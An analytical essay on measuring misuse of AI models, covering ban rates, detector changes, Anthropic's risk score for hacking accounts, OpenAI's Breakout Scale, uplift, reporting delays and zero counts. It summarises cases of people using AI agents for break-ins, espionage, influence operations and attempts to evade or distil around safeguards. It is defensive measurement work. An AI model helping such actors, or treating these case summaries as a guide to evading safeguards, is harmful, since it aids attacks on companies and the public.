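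"Mitigating" is an odd label for a harm that grew by two-thirds, and Mengesha and colleagues warn against reading the classes without the totals. The improvement comes almost entirely from OpenAI's tests of its own models, because the estimates of user numbers largely cancel out when harm is divided by exposure.

Misuse is harder to classify than accidental harm. Mengesha and colleagues tried to classify cyberattacks and deepfake scams but could classify neither. Attackers don't disclose how often they try, and failed attacks usually go unreported, so outsiders can't estimate exposure or harm well. The researchers could classify voice-cloning fraud only by measuring it against a broad population instead of the people fraudsters had targeted.

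A developer has an advantage here because it knows how many accounts and conversations it has. But the method compares two periods on the assumption that errors stay the same and cancel out, which isn't true if the developer replaced its detector between them. In that case, the developer has to correct for the new detector before it can use the four classes.

### An index of incidents and usage

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, tries to build an AI equivalent of road deaths per mile driven. Its incident index averages the growth of four series: entries in a public AI incident database, lawsuits, disclosures by OpenAI, and disclosures by Anthropic. Its usage index combines users, messages, computing volume and business spending. From 2023 to 2025, the incident index grew to 3.8 times its starting value and the usage index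 to 19 times, so incidents per unit of usage fell by about 80%.

Trout and colleagues tested this result by leaving out one or two series at a time. The ratio fell in 44 of 45 variants. The exception matters most for misuse indicators because it left out both the incident database and the lawsuits, keeping only the company disclosures. There, the incident index rose to 146 times its starting value. Trout and colleagues attribute this to gaps in the 2023 data, and they are probably right, since Anthropic has no ban figures for that year. Still, the reassuring result comes mainly from news reports and lawsuits, and is not supported by bans and other company records.

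The report contains only one comparison between incidents and usage at the same company. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold while daily ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold. Actions and reports per message therefore fell by about 12%. Trout and colleagues point out that a company that invests more in detection will find more violations, so the true rate of harm per message may have fallen further.

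A fall of 12% is too small to support a conclusion from data this rough. The comparison covers a single year. The 5.1 is an average of notices OpenAI received under EU law, actions it took on its own initiative, and content it reported to NCMEC. The first two cover only the EU, while the messages came from all over the world.

Trout and colleagues also excluded OpenAI's automated bulk removal of links in 2024, when it withdrew a feature that had made some shared conversations discoverable. This was sensible because the removals were not a response to individual violations. They made up over 80% of that year's own-initiative actions, so including them would have made the 2024 figure more than five times as large and the growth in that series less than a fifth of what it was. Moderation per message would then have appeared to fall by more than 12%, for a reason unrelated to misuse.

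They describe the wider index's validity as weak and treat its result as an indication of direction rather than a measurement. The index has only three annual data points, and its total includes both harms that happened and harms that a company prevented. It also stops in 2025, before Anthropic's jump in bans.

### Testing an eightfold rise

A developer can judge this much better than an outsider because it has the traffic, the detectors and the individual cases. Suppose it banned 10,000 accounts in one quarter and 80,000 in the same quarter a year later. The figures in this example are invented, but a developer could produce each of them from its own records. The tests below work best in order, because the first two take little work and remove causes that would distort the results of the others.

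The developer should first divide the number of bans by a measure of usage, such as active accounts. Suppose bans rose from 10,000 to 80,000 while active accounts grew from 20 million to 40 million. Bans per million accounts then rose from 500 to 2,000, so user growth explains a factor of two and leaves a factor of four unexplained. If the average account also sent twice as many messages, bans per message only doubled. Either rate can be useful, but the developer should choose one before seeing the results, or it will be tempted to pick the more flattering one.

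Next, the developer should plot bans by week and mark the date of every change in rules, detectors and review staffing. In this example, weekly bans jumped twice, first when the developer began banning accounts from unsupported locations and again when it introduced a new detector. Location was the only reason for 20,000 of the later bans. Without them, the total is 60,000, and bans per account rose threefold instead of fourfold.

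A sudden jump in the count on the date a rule or detector changed is good evidence that the change caused it, since real misuse usually builds up more gradually. But a new model may attract new kinds of misuse on the day its new safeguards start working, and clearing a backlog of old cases can produce a jump without any change in rules or detectors. Half-yearly totals like Anthropic's don't show these details.

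To measure the effect of the new detector, the developer can run the old one on the new traffic with the same settings and review standards. Suppose the old detector would have led to 30,000 bans. It found 10,000 accounts in the first quarter, so by its measure misuse tripled, or rose by a factor of 1.5 per account. The new detector accounts for the other 30,000 of the 60,000 bans.

The factor of 1.5 is probably too low. Threat actors learn to avoid the detector in use, so the old detector is likely to catch a smaller share of misuse than it did a year ago. The developer can check this by running the new detector on stored traffic from the first quarter. If it finds 16,000 accounts there, then the count by the new detector rose from 16,000 to 60,000, and misuse per account rose by a factor of 1.9. This estimate may be too high, because developers train new detectors on recent misuse, and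 these detectors may miss methods that have gone out of use. The true factor is probably between 1.5 and 1.9.

The developer can run the new detector on old traffic only if it kept that traffic. Keeping all of it would be expensive and would seriously intrude on users' privacy, but a random 5% of accounts would be enough. The new detector would find about 800 misusing accounts in such a sample, enough to estimate the total to within about 7%. The developer also has to keep a working copy of the old detector. Replacement accounts can inflate the results of both runs, so it helps to count linked accounts as one.

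The developer should then look at a detection channel that didn't change. In this example, tips from outside the company led to 120 confirmed cases in the first quarter and 400 in the later one. Confirmed cases per account rose by a factor of 1.7, with a 95% interval of about 1.4 to 2.0 for chance variation. This agrees well with the results from the two detectors. The developer should still check that the channel stayed the same, because a new reporting form or a well-publicised scandal can bring in more tips. Running the same random audit in both quarters would give an even better comparison.

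Finally, it should check precision, the share of bans that were correct. Reviewers take random samples of bans from both quarters, including those each detector would have produced in the other quarter, and judge them without knowing which quarter or detector they came from. Suppose 95% of the old detector's bans were correct in the first quarter and 90% in the later one, while 85% of the new detector's were correct in both. Removing the wrongful bans lowers the old detector's estimate from 1.5 to 1.4 and leaves the new detector's at 1.9.

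| Measure | First quarter | A year later | Increase | Increase per active account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All bans | 10,000 | 80,000 | 8.0× | 4.0× |
| Without location bans | 10,000 | 60,000 | 6.0× | 3.0× |
| Old detector in both quarters | 10,000 | 30,000 | 3.0× | 1.5× |
| New detector in both quarters | 16,000 | 60,000 | 3.8× | 1.9× |
| Outside tips | 120 | 400 | 3.3× | 1.7× |
| Old detector, correct bans only | 9,500 | 27,000 | 2.8× | 1.4× |
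| New detector, correct bans only | 13,600 | 51,000 | 3.8× | 1.9× |

The precision check also shows that, excluding location bans, the developer wrongly banned about 500 accounts in the first quarter and 9,000 in the later one. It would want to fix this even if misuse had not risen.

The best estimate is that misuse per account rose by about 60%, with a range of 40% to 100% based on the detectors and tips. That range doesn't cover misuse that every channel missed in both quarters, so a cautious analyst might widen it to between 20% and 120%, as a judgement rather than a statistical interval. Since the number of accounts doubled, total misuse roughly tripled, with a plausible range of 2.4 to 4.4 times the earlier level. The new location rule and the new detector explain the rest of the eightfold rise.

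Under Mengesha and colleagues' scheme, this risk is escalating because both exposure and misuse per account rose. The same eightfold rise in bans could have led to a different classification. If the old detector had found only 18,000 accounts in the later quarter, it would have shown a 10% fall in misuse per account, while the new detector still showed a 90% rise. The developer would then have to report the trend as unclassifiable, unless the tips or an audit could show which detector was more accurate.

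## Measuring how serious the misuse is

According to Anthropic, suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters broke into a software company and used that access to take data from roughly 200 of its customers. If they did this through one Claude account, banning it added one to the total number of banned accounts, the same as banning a spammer.

Suppose a developer bans a million spam accounts and stops 10 serious break-ins in one quarter, then bans 900,000 spam accounts and stops 20 break-ins in the next. The total falls by 10%, although the serious cases double. Giving break-ins more weight doesn't solve the problem, because the result then depends on the weight. The weighted total falls by 9% if one break-in counts as much as 1,000 spam accounts, but rises by 45% if it counts as much as 100,000. Counting cases separately by severity class avoids having to choose a weight, but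 someone still has to decide which class each case belongs in. Anthropic has published a method for classifying hacking cases by severity, and OpenAI uses one for propaganda.

### Anthropic's score for hacking accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic banned more accounts than this for hacking, but the study includes only those with enough detail to match the actor's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. An account that Anthropic stopped after one or two requests would probably not have provided enough detail.

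Each account received a score from 0 to 100, made up of three parts:

| Part | Maximum | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 35 | How clear the actor's intent was, their technical skill, intelligence about them, and their attempts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 35 | How far the model could enable the requested harm, and how risky the product they used was |
| Impact | 30 | The actual or potential consequences of the AI's involvement |

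Claude graded the actors' technical skill from their prompts and use of tools. The impact part combined the output of Anthropic's safety classifiers with investigators' judgement.

Risk formulas in security traditionally multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero in any of them makes the risk zero. Guru and colleagues added the three scores instead. For example, someone who used Claude to write working malware but has no known victims could score 28 points for threat, 25 for vulnerability and 0 for impact. Multiplying these gives 0, while adding them gives 53, which keeps the case visible before anyone gets hurt. The disadvantage is that the total measures how concerning a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

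Adding the three parts can also give very different cases the same score. An expert spy who got little from Claude and a beginner who got a great deal could both score 50. A developer using such a score should record the three parts separately, because the two cases call for different responses.

### Skill and number of techniques

Attackers' technical skill and the number of techniques they used were only weakly related to the score, though security teams often judge attackers by these factors. Skill had a correlation of 0.28 with the rest of the score, and the number of techniques had a correlation of 0.27 with the score, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Each factor therefore accounts for only 7–8% of the variation in scores (the square of the correlation).

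Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a summary of the study, gives a possible reason. The least skilled actors used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, so AI may have helped beginners use a similar range of techniques to experts. GTG-1002, which scored 100, used 30 techniques, but several low-risk actors used more.

What the actors did with Claude was more informative. Of the 832 accounts, 560 used Claude to develop malware, while only 54 used it for lateral movement, which means getting from one computer to others inside a network the attacker has already entered. Those 54 had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Part of this difference may come from the scoring itself, since Guru and colleagues write that it gives the highest risk weight to activities such as lateral movement.

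The weak correlations may also be partly due to how Guru and colleagues chose the accounts. They left out accounts with little recorded activity, which probably removed many unskilled actors who tried one thing and failed. Correlations tend to shrink when one end of the range is missing, so skill could matter more among all banned hackers than among these 832.

### Does the rise from 33% to 56% mean more danger?

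The share of actors who scored medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months of the study to 56.1% in the second six months. Guru and colleagues conclude that more actors are using AI for hacking and that their actions carry higher risk, but they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the increase. Anthropic's summary more cautiously calls the result "evidence consistent with" AI making attackers more dangerous.

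A share can rise by this much without any new dangerous actors. Starting from 100 invented accounts, each of these changes would take it from 33% to 56%:

| What changed | Medium risk or higher | Low risk | Share at medium or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (first half-year) | 33 | 67 | 33% |
| More dangerous actors | 85 | 67 | 56% |
| Better detection of dangerous actors | 85 | 67 | 56% |
| Fewer minor accounts in the sample | 33 | 26 | 56% |
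| Higher scores for the same behaviour | 56 | 44 | 56% |

Minor accounts could easily drop out of a sample like Anthropic's. If new safeguards blocked beginners sooner, their accounts would contain less activity, and fewer would have enough detail for the study. The same would happen if investigators had less time to write up small cases. In the example, the 33 dangerous accounts would then make up 56% of the sample, even though their number hadn't changed.

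The change in the number of accounts at medium risk or higher therefore depends heavily on how the 832 accounts divide between the two half-years. If each half-year contains 416, the number rose from about 139 to 233. If the first contains 521 and the second 311, the number was about 175 in both.

Changes in scoring are another possible cause. Anthropic gives the most interface points for its API and for agentic coding tools such as Claude Code, because they can automate an attack. An actor who moved from the chat window to Claude Code could gain points without changing their requests.

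The study contains evidence against this explanation. Actors who used only the chat window, only the API or only coding tools had statistically indistinguishable risk profiles. Assuming scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average would have to rise by roughly 6 points to lift the share from 33.5% to 56.1%. About 80% of actors used Claude Code over the whole year, so if each half of the year had the same number of actors, its use could have risen at most from 60% to 100%. Even then, Claude Code users would need to score 15 points higher than everyone else to produce that rise, and the study would probably have detected a gap that large.

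The comparison doesn't rule out a smaller effect, because different people may choose different products. If beginners prefer Claude Code, their lower skill could cancel out the extra interface points and make the groups look alike. Anthropic could check this by recalculating the figures for both half-years without those points. Guru and colleagues ran a similar check by leaving technical skill out of the score. The ranking of the 832 accounts hardly changed, and the top six stayed in the same order.

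The vulnerability part of the score could also have risen because Claude improved, since a more capable model can enable more harm in response to the same request. That would be a real increase in danger, but it would come from Anthropic's releases and not from a change in the people misusing Claude.

The best support for Anthropic's interpretation is a shift in what actors asked for. Searches for valid accounts inside a network rose by 8.9% and automated data theft by 6.2%, while phishing fell by 8.6% and the development of malware and other tools by 12%. One would expect this if more attackers were using Claude after breaking in. But these changes are small compared with the 1.7-fold rise in the share of riskier actors. The median number of techniques was 16 in both halves, and the most common techniques changed little.

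Some further figures would settle most of the question:

- the number of accounts in each risk class in each half-year, including a rough classification of banned accounts that lacked enough detail for the study;
- the average of each part of the score in each half-year, with and without the interface points;
- the detection channel that found each account, and the dates when detectors changed;
- the number of medium-or-higher accounts that an unchanged detector would have found in both periods.

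If the last of these rose faster than Claude's active accounts, the case for growing danger would be strong. As it stands, some real shift towards hands-on hacking seems likely, but the 1.7-fold rise does not measure how large that shift is.

### OpenAI's scale for influence operations

OpenAI rates propaganda campaigns by how far they spread, using a scale from *The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020), a paper published by the Brookings Institution, a US think tank. Nimmo, who later co-wrote one of OpenAI's threat reports, argued that researchers can't realistically measure changes in opinion while a campaign is running, but can observe whether its content moves from one community to another.

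| Category | How far the operation has got |
|---|---|
| 1 | It stays in one community on one platform |
| 2 | It spreads to other communities on one platform, or appears on several platforms without spreading |
| 3 | It spreads to new communities on several platforms |
| 4 | Mainstream media report its content |
| 5 | Celebrities, politicians or other prominent people amplify it |
| 6 | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence |

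The categories describe potential impact, which can be very different from actual harm. In May 2016 a Russian troll operation organised two rival rallies in Houston and encouraged one side to bring guns. Nimmo places this in Category 6 because of the risk of violence. Fewer than a dozen people came to the anti-Muslim rally and about 60 to the counter-protest, and nobody was hurt.

Most of the operations OpenAI has exposed received low ratings. None of the five in its May 2024 report scored above 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* reports that the Russian campaign with a fake research institute, which OpenAI exposed in August 2026, reached the lower end of Category 3.

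In October 2026 OpenAI gave a Category 5 rating to a Russian operation aimed at Latin America, the first it had disrupted at that level. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls it "Dark Clark", after Mia Clark, the invented head of a think tank called the Social Research Center. The think tank's local employees apparently didn't know they were working for Russians.

The rating was based largely on reactions outside ChatGPT. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (Johnson, 2026) describes a fake recording that circulated during protests in Bolivia, in which a supposed employee of the state water company said the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government denied it. In Peru, the operators claimed to have sent schools a fake official email telling them to hold events that referred to Stepan Bandera,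 a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that OpenAI found matching stories in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament.

A politician's reaction fits Category 5 fairly well, but the Bolivian denial is harder to place. One analyst might treat it as a government response and choose Category 6, while another might object that a denial changes no policy. Nimmo counts even hostile coverage as spread if it brings the message to a new audience, so a successful fact-check can raise an operation's rating.

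An operation can also receive more than one rating. An Iranian campaign in the same report got a Category 4 for the articles it placed in real news outlets and a Category 2 for its social media comments, which drew little engagement. Anyone counting operations by category has to decide in advance whether to use only the highest rating, or the same campaign could be counted twice.

OpenAI concludes from the 30 covert influence operations it has exposed that those that place content in real media outlets tend to reach further than those that rely on fake social media accounts. This is plausible, but it is also partly true by definition on the Breakout Scale, because mainstream coverage puts an operation in Category 4.

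Ratings also need a date, because an operation can move down the scale as well as up. OpenAI put an operation called "Stop News" in Category 3 in 2024, largely because of apparent "information partnerships", and reported on it again in October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). By August 2025 the main X account of its "Newstop Africa" brand had 172 followers, and none of the account's posts seemed to have more than four retweets. One of its TikTok videos had 63,300 views, but OpenAI found no sign that its YouTube videos had spread further.

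The scale suits campaigns that want a large audience. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that it works less well when an operation doesn't need wide exposure, for example when fake personas build relationships inside a community. A campaign that won the trust of a few ministers' advisers through private messages might stay in Category 1. The paper proposes a framework that also covers community integration and one-to-one conversations between people and AI.

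### What the two scales can be used for

| | Anthropic's risk score | Breakout Scale |
|---|---|---|
| What it rates | A banned account or a hacking technique | An influence operation at a particular time |
| What it measures | How concerning the AI-assisted activity is | How far the content has spread |
| Who scores Anthropic's and OpenAI's cases | Claude, classifiers and Anthropic's investigators | OpenAI |
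| Main evidence | Private account activity and threat intelligence | Public posts, news coverage and public reactions |
| Can an outsider repeat it? | Not without the account records | Largely, if the operation's content is known |

Nimmo designed his scale so that other researchers could reproduce a rating from observable evidence. A journalist in La Paz can find the fake recording and the government's denial, but has to rely on OpenAI to connect the recording to a Russian operation. OpenAI relied partly on what the operators had typed into ChatGPT. If a company publishes a list of the posts and articles behind each rating, outsiders can at least check how far the material spread.

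Outsiders can't repeat Anthropic's scoring, because it depends on private records and on classifiers that only Anthropic can run. Anthropic could have a few independent reviewers score a random sample of case files, with personal details removed, and publish how often they chose the same risk class. The reviewers shouldn't see the original scores until they have finished.

Neither scale supports much arithmetic. Category 4 is not twice as bad as Category 2, and there is no reason to think the step from 1 to 2 matters as much as the step from 5 to 6, so an average category would mean very little. An account with 80 points on Anthropic's score hasn't necessarily done twice the harm of one with 40, even though the score looks more precise.

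A high rating also doesn't show that AI contributed much to an operation. In most cases, OpenAI didn't see the Dark Clark operators create campaign content with ChatGPT. The Chinese network that attacked US data centres was only in Category 1, but it did use OpenAI's models to generate its content, as PC Gamer reported. A risk officer who ranked these two cases by category would put Dark Clark first, even though the model's help was less visible there.

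### Judging uplift from a case

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic judges uplift by speed, scale and depth. Even impressive case evidence for each may not show what the actor would have done without the model.

Anthropic describes an attack in which ShinyHunters affiliates took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies' systems in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. The uplift in speed depends on how long the same attack would have taken without AI, not on the AI's share of the work. If a team would have needed three weeks, AI made the attack about 15 times faster, but it saved very little time if a human with an ordinary script could have done the same in 40 hours.

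Another suspected affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and used an existing scanning tool to search them for passwords and keys left in the code. Because the existing tool did the searching, the large number of apps is weak evidence of uplift by itself. It would help to know whether the operator could have built the system around that tool without Claude.

Depth means getting further into a target or understanding more of what is there. The Russian espionage group GTG-20006 stole the software development kit for a drone's vision system, then spent several days working out the system's design, parts and suppliers. An engineer who knows such systems could estimate how long this work normally takes, which would provide a baseline for judging the claim of uplift.

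The comparison also depends on which alternative the actor had. Suppose a fraudster would deceive 10 people a month without AI, 40 with a free open-weight model and 50 with a developer's model. The developer's model adds 40 victims a month compared with no AI, but only 10 compared with the free model. If the developer bans the account and the fraudster switches to the free model, the ban prevents 10 frauds a month. The developer can accurately report either 40 or 10 extra victims, as long as it names the alternative.

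The comparison is even harder when an actor uses several models, a practice OpenAI noted in October 2025 was increasingly common. A developer can describe what its own model contributed but can't easily tell what the combination made possible.

The available cases are also a biased sample. Actors who found the model useless probably left after a few requests, so detailed case files are more likely to describe people it helped. On the other hand, logs often end before the attack does, and some help only becomes useful later, so the files can understate how much the model helped. Nobody knows which bias is larger.

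Investigators can make an estimate less speculative in several ways. If the actor was active before using AI, they can compare the number of victims or the time each attack took before and after, although the actor may also have gained experience in the meantime. The conversations can show whether the actor needed basic explanations or only wanted to save typing. Independent experts can estimate the people and hours each step would normally require, preferably without knowing what the AI did. For tasks safe to reproduce, testers can run a controlled comparison between a group using the model and a group using only the alternatives.

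A range reflects the uncertainty in an estimate better than a single number does. An entry such as "saved between two days and three weeks, compared with a skilled person using ordinary tools" is more useful than "high uplift" because a later reviewer can disagree with a specific part of it.

### Reporting severity over time

A developer should publish the number of cases in each severity class as well as its share of the total. In the example of 33 dangerous and 67 minor accounts, readers would then see that minor accounts fell from 67 to 26. The developer should also publish the number of cases it couldn't classify. If that number grows, the classified cases may no longer represent the rest.

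Changes in the scoring method need a separate check. Before making a change, the developer can rescore a random set of old cases with the new method, using exactly the evidence the original scorers saw. Since the cases and evidence are the same, any difference in scores comes from the method or from inconsistent scoring.

Suppose the set contains 300 accounts from the first half-year. The old method rated 100 of them (33%) as medium risk or higher, and the new method rates 135 (45%) that way. If the new method then gives 56% for the second half-year, about 12 points of the 23-point rise from 33% to 56% come from the change in method. The other 11 reflect a change in the cases that reached the scorers, which could still be due to better detection.

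A new version of the grading model also counts as a change of method. So does a new group of investigators, since people may become stricter or more lenient without noticing. Scoring part of the set twice shows how much the results vary even when the method stays the same. If the same scorers put 5% of cases in a different class the second time, a difference of a few points between two half-years isn't worth explaining.

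## How late the signal arrives, and what a count of zero shows

Bans, published cases and severity ratings all reflect misuse that began earlier, sometimes many months earlier. A developer that uses them to judge current risk has to allow for this delay, especially when the latest count is low or zero.

### Four parts of the delay

The delay between a model's release and a published case of misuse has four parts: from release to misuse, from misuse to detection by the developer, from detection to the ban, and from the ban to publication. They are worth recording separately because they have different causes. If detection is slow, the developer needs better detectors. A slow ban may mean the developer has too few reviewers, or that investigators are still tracing the actor's other accounts. Slow publication affects only outsiders.

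Outsiders usually know little about when misuse happened, or when the developer detected it and banned the accounts. For example, Anthropic doesn't say when it detected the Russian espionage group GTG-20006 or banned its accounts. Its September 2026 report gives only a range for all the operations it covers, which Anthropic stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic also doesn't name the version of Claude that the group used, so outsiders can't calculate the time from release to misuse.

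Microsoft (2026) investigated attacks on hotel Wi-Fi by a group it calls Storm-2945. *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026) links this group to the spies Anthropic caught. Microsoft found that the group had used AI in its operations since February 2026 and had attacked hotel networks since early May. It published these findings on 31 July and thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for their help, so Anthropic probably knew about the group by then. Anthropic published its own report on 10 September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026).

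| Part of the delay | Starts | Ends | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release to misuse | Unknown | Around February 2026, if the AI was Claude | Unknown |
| Misuse to detection | Around February 2026, if the AI was Claude | Probably by 31 July | Probably six months at most |
| Detection to ban | Probably by 31 July | By the end of August | Unknown |
| Ban to publication | By the end of August | 10 September | At least 10 days |

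If the AI that the group used in February was Claude, six to seven and a half months passed between first misuse and publication, but the group may have used another company's model. Microsoft described the attacks as ongoing on 31 July, so either Anthropic had not yet banned the group or the group continued after the ban. Even an exact ban date might therefore not show when the attacks ended.

Other cases in Anthropic's report have clearer dates. In one of the biology cases, a classifier blocked a request in May 2026, and Anthropic banned the accounts that month and published the case more than three months later. Anthropic published the GTG-1002 case about two months after detecting it. An operation that Anthropic stopped in December 2025 and didn't describe anywhere else would have gone unreported for more than eight months.

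An account's opening date is a poor substitute for the date misuse began. A group of Russian freelancers who used Claude to write software for attack drones opened their accounts between late 2025 and early 2026 but only began this work in mid-May. Measuring from the opening dates would make Anthropic's detection look months slower than it was.

Even fast detection can come too late for the first victim, since some of the break-ins in the report took only two or three hours. But fast detection can still protect later victims. GTG-20006 spent months on its targets, while GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal, attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. If those attacks were evenly spaced, cutting off the attacker's access after two days would have spared about half the companies.

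### Why the newest months look too low

When a developer sorts cases by the month in which the misuse happened, the newest months will almost always look too low, because investigators haven't found many of the cases yet. Suppose a developer usually finds 40% of a month's cases within a month of its end, 60% within two months, 80% within three, 90% within four and the rest within five. (This leaves out cases it never finds.) At the end of December, its records might look like this:

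| Month of misuse | Cases recorded so far | Share usually found by now | Estimated final count |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | 70 | 100% | 70 |
| August | 63 | 90% | 70 |
| September | 56 | 80% | 70 |
| October | 42 | 60% | 70 |
| November | 28 | 40% | 70 |

The recorded cases fall by 60% between July and November, although the amount of misuse didn't change. The correction is a simple division:

estimated final count = cases recorded so far / share usually found by now

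For November, this gives 28 / 0.4 = 70. Insurers make a similar correction for accidents that have happened but that customers haven't reported yet.

The corrected figure is less certain than a complete count. For November, the 95% range from chance alone is roughly 50 to 95. It would be much wider if the developer usually found only 5% of cases this early, because each extra recorded case would then raise the estimate by 20. In that situation it is better to wait another month than to publish an estimate.

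The developer should calculate the shares from months old enough that new cases have stopped arriving, because recent months make detection look too fast. In the example, the developer found all 28 recorded November cases quickly, but only because the cases that take longer to find aren't in the records yet.

The correction also assumes that delays stay the same, but a new detector can shorten them. Suppose the developer introduces one in November that finds 80% of cases within a month instead of 40%. If there were 70 cases in total, the developer would record 56 by the end of December. Dividing 56 by the old share of 40% gives an estimate of 140, so misuse would appear to have doubled when the developer had only become faster at finding it. If a backlog meant that reviewers got through only 20% of the cases in the first month, the developer would record 14 and underestimate the total at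 35.

After such a change, the developer has to measure the delays again, which takes several months. Until then, it could report two estimates, one based on the old delays and one based on the delays it expects from the new detector. Keeping separate delay figures for each detection channel also helps. Outside tips usually depend on someone noticing harm, so they may arrive much later than classifier flags, and a change in the mix of channels would change the overall delay.

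Published reports have the same gap in their most recent months. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers only operations the company had stopped by August, so those that began in July or August had little time to be included. Someone who plotted the cases by start date could easily mistake the resulting drop for a real decline in new operations.

### What a count of zero means

Only one of the misuse cases in the September report involved Anthropic's Fable or Mythos-class models. In that case, Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer, tried to copy the hacking abilities of Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model. Zhipu gave up on Fable because of its safeguards and turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's model.

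Anthropic says it found no malicious hacking activity on Fable or Mythos. For most other kinds of misuse, readers know only that the published cases didn't involve these models. Anthropic chose those cases because they were notable, so it may have banned ordinary spammers or fraudsters who used Fable without publishing their cases.

Even a true zero across all detected cases leaves room for misuse that nobody found. Statisticians can put an upper limit on it. If a developer expects to detect *D* cases on average, and the cases are independent, the chance that it detects none is e^(−D). This chance is 5% when *D* is about 3. A developer that detects nothing can therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, an expected number of detected cases above 3. To get the limit for all cases, it divides by the detection rate:

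95% upper limit on expected cases = 3 / detection rate

| Detection rate | Upper limit after zero detected cases |
|---|---|
| 100% | 3 |
| 50% | 6 |
| 20% | 15 |
| 5% | 60 |

At a detection rate of 20%, a count of zero is compatible with anything from no misuse to an expected 15 cases. The 15 is an upper limit, not a best estimate. Anthropic doesn't publish a detection rate for Fable or Mythos, so outsiders can't calculate the limit for these models.

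Delay raises the limit further. If a developer eventually finds 20% of cases but has so far found only half of those, its detection rate to date is 10%, and the limit is 30. The formula, like capture–recapture, puts no limit on the number of operations that the detectors had no chance of finding.

What a count of zero shows also depends on how much the model has been used. Suppose an older model has had 100 million conversations and an estimated 300 misuse operations, or three per million conversations. A new model has had 1 million conversations and no detected operations. At the old model's misuse rate, the new model would have three operations on average. A developer that detects 20% of operations would expect to find 0.6 of them, and would find none 55% of the time. The new model would need about 5 million conversations before a count of zero was good evidence that its misuse rate was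 lower.

Fable and Mythos may have had too little use for a zero to be surprising, since they are newer than most of the models in the report. Other explanations are also possible, and a developer could test each of them with its own records:

| Explanation for the zero | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Too little time or use | At the older models' misuse rate, the developer would have expected to detect less than one case |
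| Restricted access | Actors try to get access to the model and fail |
| Stronger safeguards | The model blocks many attempts, and actors switch to other models |
| No need for the best model | Actors succeed with older models and rarely try the new one |
| Weak detection | The developer misses many planted test cases on the new model |

The September report contains some evidence in favour of restricting access. The general public can't use Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, and Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil them. At least one criminal, GTG-50020, tried more than a dozen ways to get access to a Claude model before its release, and all of them failed.

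There is also evidence that safeguards affect misuse. Zhipu's staff chose their next targets because they thought those targets had weaker safeguards. In one of the biology cases, Anthropic's classifiers limited a researcher to two of its weakest models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* describes the safeguards on Fable 5 as extremely restrictive and predicts that they will make attacks harder.

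When misuse moves to another model, a count for the new model alone understates it, so a developer should also track misuse across all its models. The move can still reduce the harm, because a weaker model may be less useful. In the researcher's case, Anthropic judged that Claude had mostly given clerical help and that a stronger model would have helped much more.

The count of zero is thus consistent with working safeguards and access limits. It provides little evidence about how much harm Fable or Mythos could do without them, so it would be a poor reason to relax the safeguards or the limits.

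### Did company reports give earlier notice?

In autumn 2026, government agencies reported a wave of AI-assisted hacking. Comparing their warnings with the developers' reports can show whether the developers gave earlier notice.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) on 24 November. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were using agentic frameworks, programs that let AI agents carry out the steps of an attack. Security testers originally built these tools to check their clients' defences.

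According to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), the FBI warned on 13 November that one framework, ARTEX, had been used maliciously since at least August. On 5 December, it issued a second warning about the whole class of tools, describing campaigns against government, law enforcement and other critical sectors since at least October (Skinner, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, 2026).

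| Warning | Published | Activity dates from | Minimum delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI on ARTEX | 13 November | August or earlier | About 10 weeks |
| NCSC on AI-assisted attacks | 24 November | September | About 8 weeks |
| FBI on agentic frameworks | 5 December | October or earlier | 5 weeks |

These signals from outside the AI companies were late too. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September software makers were fixing security flaws at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that by 3 November experts had still not seen a matching rise in the exploitation of such flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC dated the rise in AI-assisted attacks to September.

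The statements could both be true, since AI-assisted attacks could have become more common while the total number of attacks stayed about the same. But victims and investigators probably also needed several weeks to find the break-ins and work out that AI agents had carried them out. A risk officer who saw little in the outside signals in October and concluded that nothing was happening would probably have been wrong.

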